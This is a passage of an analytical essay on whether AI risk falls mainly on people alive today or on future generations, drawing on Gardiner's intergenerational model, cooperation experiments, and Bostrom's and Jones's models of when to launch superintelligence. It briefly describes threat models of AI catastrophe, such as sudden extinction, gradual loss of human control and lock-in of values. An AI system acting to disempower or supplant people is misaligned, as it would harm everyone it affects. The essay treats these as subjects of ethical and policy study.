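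Even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in five years' time amounts to more expected deaths than the world's yearly total of a little over 60 million. Whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent matters more than any of the dates in the table, and experts disagree widely about it. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a forecasting tournament that asked about extinction from AI by 2100, estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding the most extreme answers at either end. At one in a million, the expected deaths among people now alive come to about 8,000, which would not make AI an outstanding danger.

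A count of deaths also leaves out how much life each person loses. People alive today would lose more years, on average, by dying in five years than by dying in sixty, when they would already be old. On the same projections, they would lose roughly 350 billion years of life in a catastrophe five years from now, about 240 billion in one twenty years from now, and about 40 billion in one sixty years from now. Delaying the catastrophe from five years to sixty would cut deaths among today's population by two thirds and the years of life lost by almost nine tenths.

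Nobody knows when a catastrophe would come, so a better estimate averages over several dates. A sceptic might think that a catastrophe, if one occurs, has a 10 per cent chance of coming in five years, a 30 per cent chance of coming in twenty and a 60 per cent chance of coming in sixty. On average, 55 per cent of today's population, about 4.6 billion people, would still be alive when it came. At a 1 per cent risk, that is 46 million expected deaths. Alexander's argument that the living have a great deal at stake therefore doesn't depend on very short timelines, though the stake shrinks quickly if one counts years of life instead of deaths.

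### Climate change also reaches the living

Even if short timelines make AI risk a problem for the living, climate change is one too. Luke Grant and colleagues, in *Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes* (2025), estimated how many extreme events people born in different years will live through. They called a person's exposure unprecedented if it exceeded what 99.99 per cent of people would have experienced in a climate without human-caused warming. If warming is held to 1.5°C, 52 per cent of people born in 2020 will have unprecedented exposure to heatwaves. If it reaches 3.5°C by 2100, that share rises to 92 per cent, and 29 per cent will have unprecedented exposure to crop failures and 14 per cent to river floods.

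These children are six years old now, so they already count among the living. On a path to about 2.7°C of warming, which current policies imply, the share of people with unprecedented exposure is at least twice as high among those born in 2020 as among those born in 1960, for each of the six kinds of event that Grant and colleagues studied. These percentages can't be compared directly with the expected deaths in the table, because they measure exposure, and many people will get through more heatwaves than their grandparents did without serious injury.

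If timelines are short, AI risk differs from climate change in how its harm is spread across age groups. An AI catastrophe in five years would kill the old and the young together, which gives most living people a common interest in preventing it. Climate change harms the young much more than the old. A distant AI catastrophe would resemble climate change in this respect, since few people now past middle age would live to see it. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks* suggests that AI risks may materialise sooner than many climate impacts. That is reasonable for sudden catastrophes, but some climate impacts are already here.

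### How much prevention self-interest would pay for

The living have a reason to prevent a catastrophe, but how much they should spend on it is a separate question. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should answer it with the cost-benefit analysis they already use for road safety or pollution, which values a small reduction in each citizen's risk of death. They think this analysis alone would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments now do, without counting anyone not yet born.

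The United States has about 340 million people, so a programme that lowered the risk of a near-term catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation. US agencies value each death they expect a rule to prevent at over ten million dollars. At ten million dollars each, those lives are worth roughly 3.4 trillion dollars. If the catastrophe were sixty years away, the programme would save roughly a third as many people now alive, and the usual discounting would reduce its value much further. The estimate depends on the programme lowering the risk by that amount, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

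Shulman and Thornley prefer this approach partly because strong forms of longtermism could require too much of present citizens. If the interests of every possible future person count in full, a government might have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. Shulman and Thornley concede that their own approach does not justify some projects, such as refuges in which a small group could survive and rebuild, because these would save very few present lives. They suggest that governments could still pay for such projects to the extent that citizens are willing to contribute to humanity's long-term future.

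Their argument is about what a government should do for all its citizens, and it doesn't apply to one person deciding alone. If a billion dollars lowers the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, a donor who gives $1,000 lowers it by one in ten billion. If the donor's life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth a tenth of a cent to them. But everyone else alive gets the same protection, so the gift saves about 0.8 of a life in expectation. A purely selfish person would keep the money, though someone who cared about all living people might well give it away. Self-interest therefore gives people a reason to act together but not alone, which is the commons problem in Gardiner's global storm. Short timelines remove much of the conflict between generations, but they don't solve this commons problem.

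Even people who care about everyone alive may have better uses for their money than preventing extinction. Eli Lifland, who later helped grade *AI 2027*, tested the claim that existential risks (threats of extinction or permanent ruin) deserve priority whether or not future people count. He concluded that ranking these risks first may require caring about future people. In the last example, $1,000 saves 0.8 of a life, so preventing extinction costs about $1,200 per life saved. That is less than the roughly $4,500 that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated at the time for saving a life through measures such as mosquito nets. But the easiest safety work probably gets done first. If further reductions in risk cost ten times as much, the cost per life rises to $12,000, and mosquito nets save more living people for the same money. Someone who also counts a hundred future people for each one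 alive today would prefer to prevent extinction at either price.

Yglesias answered that "the whole idea of prioritizing here is a little bit fake". He said he could always give more to global health but could do little more that was useful about AI risk, since writing about it in every column would only bore his readers. He also hadn't met anyone who needed just another 75 million dollars to carry out a plan that would probably avert extinction. This fairly describes an individual donor's position in 2022. It helps less with large public decisions, such as whether to slow AI development for several years, because a government then has to decide how much present benefit to give up for each reduction in risk.

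The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, raised different worries in a reply to Alexander. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he worried that people who join the effort to save their own lives might leave if AI progress slowed and the danger no longer seemed near. They might also ignore futures in which humanity survives but AI has locked in bad values. And some might learn how much aligned AI could do for the present generation, decide that the risk was worth taking, and try to speed up AI development. Progress has not slowed, and has been faster than most people expected. His last two worries still apply because they concern what people want from AI as well as when it arrives.

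### Who dies and where most of the loss lies

If one counts only deaths, an extinction that kills 8 billion people is mostly a tragedy for the living. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the greater part of the loss would be the future generations who would never exist. He compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. From the standpoint of self-interest, the two are almost the same, since hardly anyone would survive the first. But at today's population the first war would leave about 80 million people, who could rebuild, as Yglesias notes in retelling the example.

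The size of that further loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise have survived. If 100 million people were born each year for another thousand years, that would add 100 billion people, and today's 8.3 billion would make up less than 8 per cent of all the lives at stake. On a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist, those later births add nothing to the case for preventing extinction, because nobody suffers from never having been born. Others think that preventing so many worthwhile lives would be an immense loss even if it wronged nobody in particular. Both sides can accept Alexander's argument that AI might kill the reader, but they will disagree about how much more safety is worth pursuing once the living have protected themselves.

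Climate change raises this problem in a milder form. Emissions affect who will be born, but most forecasts of a hotter world still include billions of future people living in it. Gardiner objects on behalf of people who will exist and suffer. Extinction in the near future would harm the present generation and leave no later ones to suffer, so it doesn't fit his picture of one generation passing a burden to the next.

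Whether an AI catastrophe falls mainly on the living depends as much on the kind of harm as on the timeline. Suppose humans permanently lose control twenty years from now, and ten billion people are alive throughout the following five hundred years. Those five centuries would contain 5,000 billion years of human life, of which people alive today would live about 240 billion, or 5 per cent. If the catastrophe were instead a sudden extinction on the same date, people alive today would make up 74 per cent of the dead. For someone who expects advanced AI within five years, extinction is therefore mainly a problem for the living, but lasting subjection would fall mainly on people not yet born.

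The share is even lower if the harms come slowly. If people gradually lost influence to AI but felt little of the damage for sixty years, those now alive would live through less than 1 per cent of the five centuries that followed, and many would have enjoyed the prosperous decades beforehand. They would still have some selfish reason to prevent the loss, especially those who are now children, but a much weaker one than Alexander gives. An adult acting only on self-interest could sensibly take the benefits and leave the problem to someone else.

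## How one generation passes costs to the next

Someone who enjoys the benefits of AI and leaves the losses to people born later is passing the buck, in Gardiner's sense. Gardiner compares two simple models to explain why he thinks buck-passing between generations is harder to stop than a prisoner's dilemma between countries.

### Two models compared

The parties in a prisoner's dilemma live at the same time, whereas those in the pure intergenerational problem are generations that never overlap, care only about what happens in their own time, and can affect later generations but not earlier ones. Gardiner sums up each model in two claims.

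| | Prisoner's dilemma | Pure intergenerational problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preference about what all do | Every party prefers that all restrict their pollution rather than none | *Almost* every generation prefers that all restrict their pollution rather than all overpollute |
| Preference about one's own conduct | Each party prefers not to restrict its own pollution, whatever the others do | Each generation prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do |

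The first generation is the exception that the word "almost" refers to. Suppose restraint leaves a party 2 units worse off, and each polluter does 3 units of harm to every party it can affect. Four countries polluting at the same time all harm one another, whereas each of four successive generations harms only those that come after it.

| | If all restrain | If all pollute |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four countries | −2 | −9 |
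| Generation 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Generation 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Generation 3 | −2 | −6 |
| Generation 4 | −2 | −9 |

Each country would gain 7 from an agreement that every country kept. If every generation kept such an agreement, the fourth would also gain 7, the third 4 and the second 1, but the first would lose 2. Each generation saves 2 by polluting, because it can't change the damage it inherited.

Once the first generation has polluted, the second has lost 3 whatever happens next. It ends with −3 if everyone from then on pollutes and −5 if everyone restrains themselves, so it now has no selfish reason to want general restraint either. If it pollutes too, the third generation faces the same choice, with outcomes of −6 or −8. Gardiner calls this a domino effect. The effect could also discourage a generation that is not wholly selfish but restrains itself only in return for its predecessors' restraint.

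Penalties could solve the countries' problem, since a fine of more than 2 would make restraint the cheaper option. The fourth generation would want to fine the first in the same way, but couldn't because the first would already be dead.

A government might get round this by borrowing to pay the first generation 3 for its restraint and leaving the debt to the next three generations, which would avoid losses of 9 between them. If later people honoured the debt, the first generation would gain 1 and the others 6 in total. But the later generations would be paying their predecessors not to harm them, and Gardiner warns that relying on the present generation's self-interest encourages extortion.

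Gardiner also dislikes the label "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma", because the two models call for different policies. The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler had suggested that part of the climate problem resembles a stag hunt, in which hunters who each settle for a hare would all do better by catching a stag together. If so, governments mainly need help coordinating. Gardiner replied that if governments favour the people alive now, the weak agreements they already have may be the best outcome for them. Better science wouldn't change their minds either, since they could understand the danger fully and still expect other people to suffer it.

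### How the losses grow

The example holds the cost of restraint at 2 and the damage at 3 for every generation. Gardiner thinks the real climate problem gets worse over time, and he describes several "multiplier effects".

Delay can become more harmful over time. If each generation's pollution did 50% more damage than the previous generation's, the four generations would end with 0, −3, −7.5 and −14.25. The temptation to keep polluting would also grow if stopping meant a larger loss for each generation, since a generation that would lose 6 by stopping avoids that loss by continuing.

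Delay can also harm more generations. Gardiner imagines that climate change already threatens generations A, B and C, and would also harm D and E if A did nothing. A would then have failed to help B and C, and it would have harmed D and E, which could have escaped altogether. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help, so they would judge A more severely for what it did to D and E.

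The last multiplier is the tragic choice mentioned earlier, in which a generation past a dangerous threshold emits more in self-defence. Gardiner thinks the generation whose delay forced that choice acted wrongly. In this situation, even a generation that cares about its successors passes costs on to them, so better motives alone would not solve the problem.

### Experiments with successive groups

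Researchers can test, at least for small sums, whether people are as selfish towards their successors as the model assumes. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues arranged participants in a sequence of five-person groups, which they called generations. Each group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow, which gives an average of five groups per game. A selfish player would always take 20, because later groups had no way to reward restraint or punish greed.

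Most players restrained themselves, with 68 per cent taking 10 units or fewer, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that continued to a second group, only 4 passed on a full pool. Two pools were left for the third group and none for the fourth. A minority of greedy players caused most of the depletion. If cooperators always took 10 units and everyone else took 20, all five members of a group would have to cooperate to save the pool. When 68 per cent of people cooperate, that happens in only about 15 per cent of groups.

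Hauser and colleagues then ran another 20 games in which each member voted for an amount and everyone received the median amount. All 20 pools survived to the end. Under this rule, three cooperators out of five are enough. At a cooperation rate of 68 per cent, about 81 per cent of groups would have at least three. The cooperation rate also rose, to 88 per cent, which would raise the share of such groups to almost 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues explain the rise partly by people who will make a sacrifice as long as others can't take advantage of it.

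Voting worked less well when it bound only three of the five members and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 per cent of pools lasted fifteen generations under this partial vote, against 84 per cent when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, which did not bind every country. Penalties within a generation also seem to help somewhat. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of a group punish one another but not members of earlier or later groups, which only partly succeeded in sustaining cooperation.

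The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) reports a gloomier result from an experiment by Jennifer Jacquet, Manfred Milinski and colleagues. The researchers gave each member of a six-person group €40 and ten rounds to contribute to a climate account, which paid for an advertising campaign about climate change. If the group's contributions reached €120, it secured a further €45 per person; otherwise it had a 90 per cent chance of losing that bonus. Some groups would receive the bonus the next day and others after seven weeks. For the rest, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide over the following decades.

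| When the reward came | Groups that reached €120 | Average contribution per group |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| After seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Over decades, as oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

When the reward came the next day, members earned more by cooperating. If each member gave €20 and the group succeeded, each received €65. If nobody gave anything, each could expect €44.50. When the reward was trees, a member who gave €20 kept €20 and a member who gave nothing kept €40, so the only reason to contribute was concern for other people or the climate. The players still gave about €9.50 each on average, and one group reached €116. In Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, Jacquet finds this somewhat promising, because the players were anonymous and could neither punish one another nor earn a good reputation.

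The results of the two experiments are more alike than their headlines suggest. In both, many people gave something up for later beneficiaries, but voluntary restraint still failed. Only Hauser and colleagues tried a binding vote, and it is unclear whether a majority would have voted for the trees. An oak's benefits come slowly and are shared so widely that nobody could say whom they helped, whereas players in Hauser's game knew that the next five people would receive the same kind of money. Players in the tree experiment might also have cared about the future but doubted that a few trees would do much for it, so the failure of all eleven groups can't be attributed to selfishness alone.

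### Overlapping generations and love of children

An obvious objection to Gardiner's pure model is that it doesn't describe real people, because generations overlap and most parents care what happens to their children. Overlap might help by letting the young bargain with the old and by giving the old a personal reason for restraint.

Generations could bargain through pensions. Workers might agree to support only retired people who had cut their emissions, and expect the same treatment from their own children. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) cites the economist Antonio Rangel's theoretical result that self-interest can sustain cooperation between overlapping generations, but only under strong assumptions. A later experiment found more limited evidence for this. Overlap contributed to cooperation, but through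 a mixture of altruism and expected reciprocity.

A personal stake in the future can also make people more careful. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players cooperated more with future generations when they had a 50 per cent chance of passing a shared resource on to themselves, except when they also heard a recording of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect the voices suggested a large crowd, in which any one person or their descendants would be less likely to benefit.

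Love of children can change the result in the four-generation example. Suppose the first generation counts a loss to its children at half the weight of its own, a loss to its grandchildren at a quarter and a loss to its great-grandchildren at an eighth. If it pollutes, each later generation loses 3, which the first generation counts as 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 2.625. This is more than the 2 it would save by polluting, so it restrains itself. If the damage skipped the children and began with the grandchildren, the total would fall to 1.125 and the first generation would pollute, so love of children might not prevent slower harms.

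This calculation treats a generation as one person. A couple who give up their car protect everyone's grandchildren by a tiny amount, and almost none of that benefit goes to their own. Hourdequin (2026) points out in *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"* that it may not be clear to people that their own children and grandchildren will benefit from serious cuts in emissions. To protect their descendants, parents need other parents to act as well, which brings back the commons problem. They may also care only about future people in their own country. In two experiments with more than 3,000 people, *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* found that participants made more sustainable choices when the benefits went to future members of their own group. The second experiment compared Japan and China.

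Gardiner's fullest answer to the objection is that institutions fail to register people's concern. In his essay on collective responsibility, he calls this obliviousness and distinguishes it from two other reasons a generation might behave as if it cared only about itself. It might be ruthless and really not care, or it might be shallow and mistaken about what is good for it, such as endless consumption. He thinks both contribute to climate change, but obliviousness matters most.

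The voting experiment supports him, since the same kinds of people ruined the pool when they acted separately and saved it when a rule combined their preferences. Hauser also cites a United Nations survey of 73,000 people in which 80 per cent wanted stronger climate action from their governments, though he adds that "Talk is cheap". He also describes an American experiment with money at stake, in which participants were willing to give a climate charity an average of $225 from a $450 windfall and underestimated how many others were willing to fight climate change.

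Overlap also lets people pass the buck to others who are already alive. Hourdequin calls one version the "Handoff Approach", in which a speaker describes the climate crisis to students and then tells them that their generation can solve it. Gardiner says in *Paris in a Stormy Climate* that his theory predicts policies that do something about climate change but mainly protect older people and the elite. The objection therefore succeeds against the pure model, in which no generation has any reason for restraint, but it is weaker against the claim that people restrain themselves too little, especially where the harm is slow and falls on strangers.

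### Where AI fits the model

The emissions from powering AI fit the model as it stands, and Hauser warns that heavy use of AI, even to help future generations, could make climate change worse. For harms from AI itself, the answer depends on four of the conditions for an intergenerational storm. The remaining condition, that decision-makers care mainly about what happens in their own time, depends more on people and institutions than on the kind of harm.

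| | Sudden catastrophe | Gradual loss of influence | Inherited dependence | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits early, costs late | Usually not | If the loss takes generations | If the costs outweigh the benefits passed on | Usually |
| Later people can't sanction earlier ones | Nobody may be left to do so | Increasingly | Partly | Yes, once the deciders are dead |
| Each generation faces the same choice | No | Until people lose the power to choose | Yes | No |
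| Delay makes it worse | The risk may rise | Yes | Yes | Only before it happens |

A sudden catastrophe is the clearest case that doesn't fit this structure. If it kills the builders along with everyone else, no successors remain to suffer −3, −6 and −9, so building the system is reckless but isn't buck-passing. A system that stayed harmless for sixty years before it acted would be an exception, since most of its builders would have had the benefits and died. Even then, later generations would not be repeating the choice.

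Several generations could each risk human extinction. If each of four generations accepted a 5 per cent chance of extinction in return for better technology, humanity would have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving all four. Each generation would have a selfish reason for caution, because it would bear the risk it took. But it would also be risking the existence of everyone who might come later, and a generation that cared only about itself would ignore that part of the loss.

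Gardiner distinguishes front-loaded goods, which benefit the generation that produces them and burden later ones, from back-loaded goods, which burden the generation that produces them and benefit later ones. His model predicts that each generation will produce too many of the first and too few of the second. Alignment research, which aims to prevent an AI catastrophe, is a back-loaded good if advanced AI is eighty years away, because most of the people who fund it will be dead before it is needed, but if advanced AI is five years away, they will benefit from it themselves.

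Gradual loss of influence fits Gardiner's model better. Restraint would mean keeping people in charge of decisions that AI systems could make more cheaply. Each generation saves money by handing over a few more decisions, and each handover leaves later people with less control. But the model fits only if the process is slow enough that the people handing over decisions escape the results. If it were fast, people might still hand over decisions, because a company that held back could lose out to its rivals, but that would be a conflict between contemporaries.

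The process would also end differently from climate change. A later generation in a hotter world can still decide how much to emit, but if people eventually lost control over important decisions, they could no longer make such choices. Suppose, in the four-generation example, that people lose control after the second generation's handover. The third and fourth generations would each lose 6 because of what the first two did. The chain would stop there because neither would have the power to exploit later generations or to choose restraint.

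Overlap between generations may protect the young less well with AI than with climate change. The old now depend on younger people to pay for their pensions, staff their hospitals and run the economy, which gives the young bargaining power. If AI systems did that work, as Kulveit and colleagues expect in their account of gradual disempowerment, the young would have little to withhold, though they might still have a vote and their parents' affection.

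Inherited dependence on AI is probably the closest match to climate change. A generation that stops training doctors and engineers to work without AI saves the cost of that training, and it may notice no harm while people with the old skills are still around. Its children inherit a society with fewer teachers and fewer organisations that can manage without AI. If independence from AI would take the first generation 2 units of effort, it might take the second 4 and the third 8. All of Gardiner's multipliers can apply. Restraint becomes harder, the dependence reaches people who could have avoided it, and a generation that can't defend its power grid without AI may have to give AI still more control to stay safe.

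At some point it could even be right to remain dependent. If becoming independent would mean a loss of 8 for the third generation and spare the fourth a loss of 3, restraint would do more harm than good. The third generation would then have a decent excuse, and most of the blame would belong to those who let the loss grow to 8.

Dependence is not always harmful, however. People today depend on electricity and would die in large numbers without it, but few of them resent the generations that built the grid. AI systems might likewise leave behind cures and wealth that last for centuries. If each generation's use of AI imposed a loss of 3 on every later generation but also gave it a gain of 4, later generations would have no complaint, and the model wouldn't apply. Gardiner's own version avoids this difficulty because he stipulates modest benefits for the group that acts and severe harms for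 those that follow. Anyone who applies it to dependence on AI has to show that later generations would lose more than they gained, which would be hard to do in advance.

Lock-in resembles the pool in Hauser's experiment. If one group takes too much, all later groups get nothing, however well they would have behaved. Similarly, a generation that used AI to fix its own values or rulers in place would make that choice for all its successors, who would have no such decision left to pass on.

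## Why the living and the unborn may want different speeds

If advanced AI led to cures for most diseases and for ageing, people alive today who would otherwise die within a few decades could live for centuries. Each year of delay would deprive some of them of that chance. People born after the delay would lose little from it and would benefit from any safety work done in the meantime.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out how fast humanity should develop superintelligence under the person-affecting view, in which only existing people count. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. Some critics warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it.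 About 170,000 people already die every day.

### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

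(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people an average of only 60 years, it would fall to 33 per cent. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after it. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limits would rise from 97 to 98.6 per cent and from 33 to 67 per cent.

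The calculation assumes that everyone benefits. In the forum debate on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter suggested that the rich might keep the treatments for themselves. If only one person in a hundred received them and the rest lived as long as they do now, average remaining life after success would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 25 per cent.

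### How long the living should wait

Humanity could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom supposes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls by a fixed fraction *g* each year. The wait that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy is then

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

If the result is zero or less, they should launch at once. Otherwise they should wait as long as another year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths take in that year. They should launch when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, this threshold is about 19 per cent, whether the risk began at 20 per cent or 80.

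| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research reduces the danger quickly, a short wait is enough. If progress is very slow, many people now alive would die before the research helped them much, so waiting is worthwhile only if the starting risk is very high.

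These waits are probably too short even for the living. Bostrom gives everyone a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are far from old age. In his model, 22 per cent of people now alive die within ten years, while UN projections imply about 8 per cent. With death rates based on those projections, a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of roughly ten years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 7 per cent.

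Bostrom also considers people who care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never therefore falls from 97 to 44 per cent. In the case where his original formula gave a best wait of eight months, discounting lengthens it to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once, because people who discount the future want the better life soon.

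Most people would also refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom allows for this reluctance by making the value of a life rise more slowly than its length, so that a life twice as long is only about 1.7 times as good. When he adds this to the discounting and the better quality of life, the best wait in the same case is 1.1 years.

In his fuller models, safety research goes fastest just after developers have a working system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment. Research may not progress as he supposes. He adds that longer waits would be acceptable if ordinary medicine slowed ageing first. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a wait of fifty years would carry about the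 same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

### The old and the young

An average over everyone now alive hides large differences between them. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. By his formula, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with a remaining life expectancy of ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years should want to wait almost thirteen years.

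Even this comparison understates the difference, because it uses a constant death rate for each person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If the only benefit were a longer life, that person would gain almost nothing from launching this year instead of in ten years, while a patient with advanced cancer might sensibly accept very poor odds of a successful launch.

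Many people think policy should give extra weight to the worst off. Bostrom argues that this would bring the best launch date forward, because the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The opposite could follow if a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life, because the young would then have more to lose from a failed launch. He rejects this idea, partly because superintelligence might restore old people's health. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

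Love within families complicates these preferences. A grandmother might accept a delay she would not survive for the sake of her grandchildren, while her children might want to hurry for her sake. Bostrom thinks such concerns may roughly cancel out. That is plausible among the living, but the unborn cannot yet care about anyone, so they have no concern for the living to offset the concern the living have for them.

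Older people gain from faster AI development, while younger people gain from caution. As with climate change, the old therefore have a selfish reason to leave the young with more risk. But they have a better excuse with AI, because they would be trying to stay alive.

### Launching now or in fifty years

The gap is wider between the living and the unborn. Consider an invented scenario that uses Bostrom's formula. Humanity can launch now at a risk of 20 per cent, or wait fifty years and launch at a risk of 2 per cent. As in his model, one in 40 people die each year until launch.

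| | Launch now | Launch in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people now alive who reach the launch | 100% | 29% |
| Average years of life left for people now alive | 1,120 | 422 |
| Humanity's chance of surviving the launch | 80% | 98% |

The first average is 0.8 × 1,400. For the second, people now alive live an average of 28.5 years during the wait. The 28.65 per cent who reach the launch then have a 98 per cent chance of another 1,400 years, which adds about 393 years to the average. With realistic death rates, almost half of today's population would reach the launch, and the average would be roughly 700 years. The living would still do much better by launching now.

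A later launch improves humanity's chance of surviving by 18 percentage points but shortens the expected life of each person now alive by about 700 years, a total loss of about 5.8 trillion years for 8.3 billion people. If people born later would also live for 1,400 years, the improvement would outweigh that loss once there were more than about 23 billion of them, which is less than three times today's population. Anyone who counts future lives equally and expects humanity to last should therefore wait, though someone who holds a person-affecting view can still prefer to launch now.

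The conflict arises mainly because waiting can make the launch safer. Living people die during the delay, and later people get most of the benefit. If safety never improved, a delay would help nobody, and humanity would have to choose between launching now and never launching. Later generations would then face much the same gamble as the living, with a chance of far longer lives if the launch succeeded and no lives if it failed.

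Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, judges the timing of a launch by humanity's chance of survival. Waiting allows time to make the launch safer but exposes humanity to other threats, such as war or engineered disease. The ordinary deaths of individuals don't count against waiting, because humanity survives them. Suppose those other threats carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, while the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Humanity's chance of survival is highest after a wait of about 29 years, when the launch risk is just under 1 per cent. With the same starting risk and rate of research, the best wait for the living under Bostrom's original formula is eight months.

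Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if all possible future people count, reducing the risk of extinction is worth even a very long delay. The future could last for billions of years, so lowering that risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years. His later paper doesn't contradict this, because it counts only people who are already alive.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

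The economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

Jones found that the best length of time depends greatly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people become richer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a year of life is now worth 6 units and an AI would make everyone ten times richer for good. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the extra wealth adds 2.3 units a year, and people should accept a risk of up to 28 per cent. If no amount of wealth could add more than 1 unit a year, they should accept at most 14 per cent.

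The limit is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years do not lose value the way extra income does. If the AI in the second case also doubled people's lifespans, the limit would rise from 14 to 57 per cent. Jones likewise found that a planner should tolerate much more total risk if AI lowers death rates. Hopes of better medicine are therefore a stronger reason for a dangerous launch than hopes of wealth, at least for people who are already fairly well off.

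Slower progress would not always benefit the unborn. In earlier work, Jones argued that people value safety more as they grow richer, so a wealthy society may choose to give up some growth to be safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) applied this idea to extinction, suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it can build terrible weapons but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period and improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if it raised the risk at first.

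### Consent and what people want

Bostrom's model measures what would lengthen people's lives, but people might still refuse the gamble. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compares the release of a powerful new AI system to a taxi driver's offer to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

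Häggström asks for democratic consent, from well-informed voters in elections that put AI risk at the centre. He doesn't think every person should have to agree, as a patient must before surgery, because that would give each of eight billion people a veto and hardly any large project could go ahead. He also warns against judging each new system separately. If companies released 35 systems, each with a 2 per cent risk of causing extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct by the end.

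In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that the model leaves out consent. He would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people, if offered a thousand-year life at a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would find the question absurd. This is a guess, as he cites no survey. If he is right, a government that launched advanced AI to raise people's life expectancy would be overriding their wishes.

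In the debate on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment came up earlier, made a related objection that people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. He also complained that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the patient in this comparison stands for eight billion people, who may want different things.

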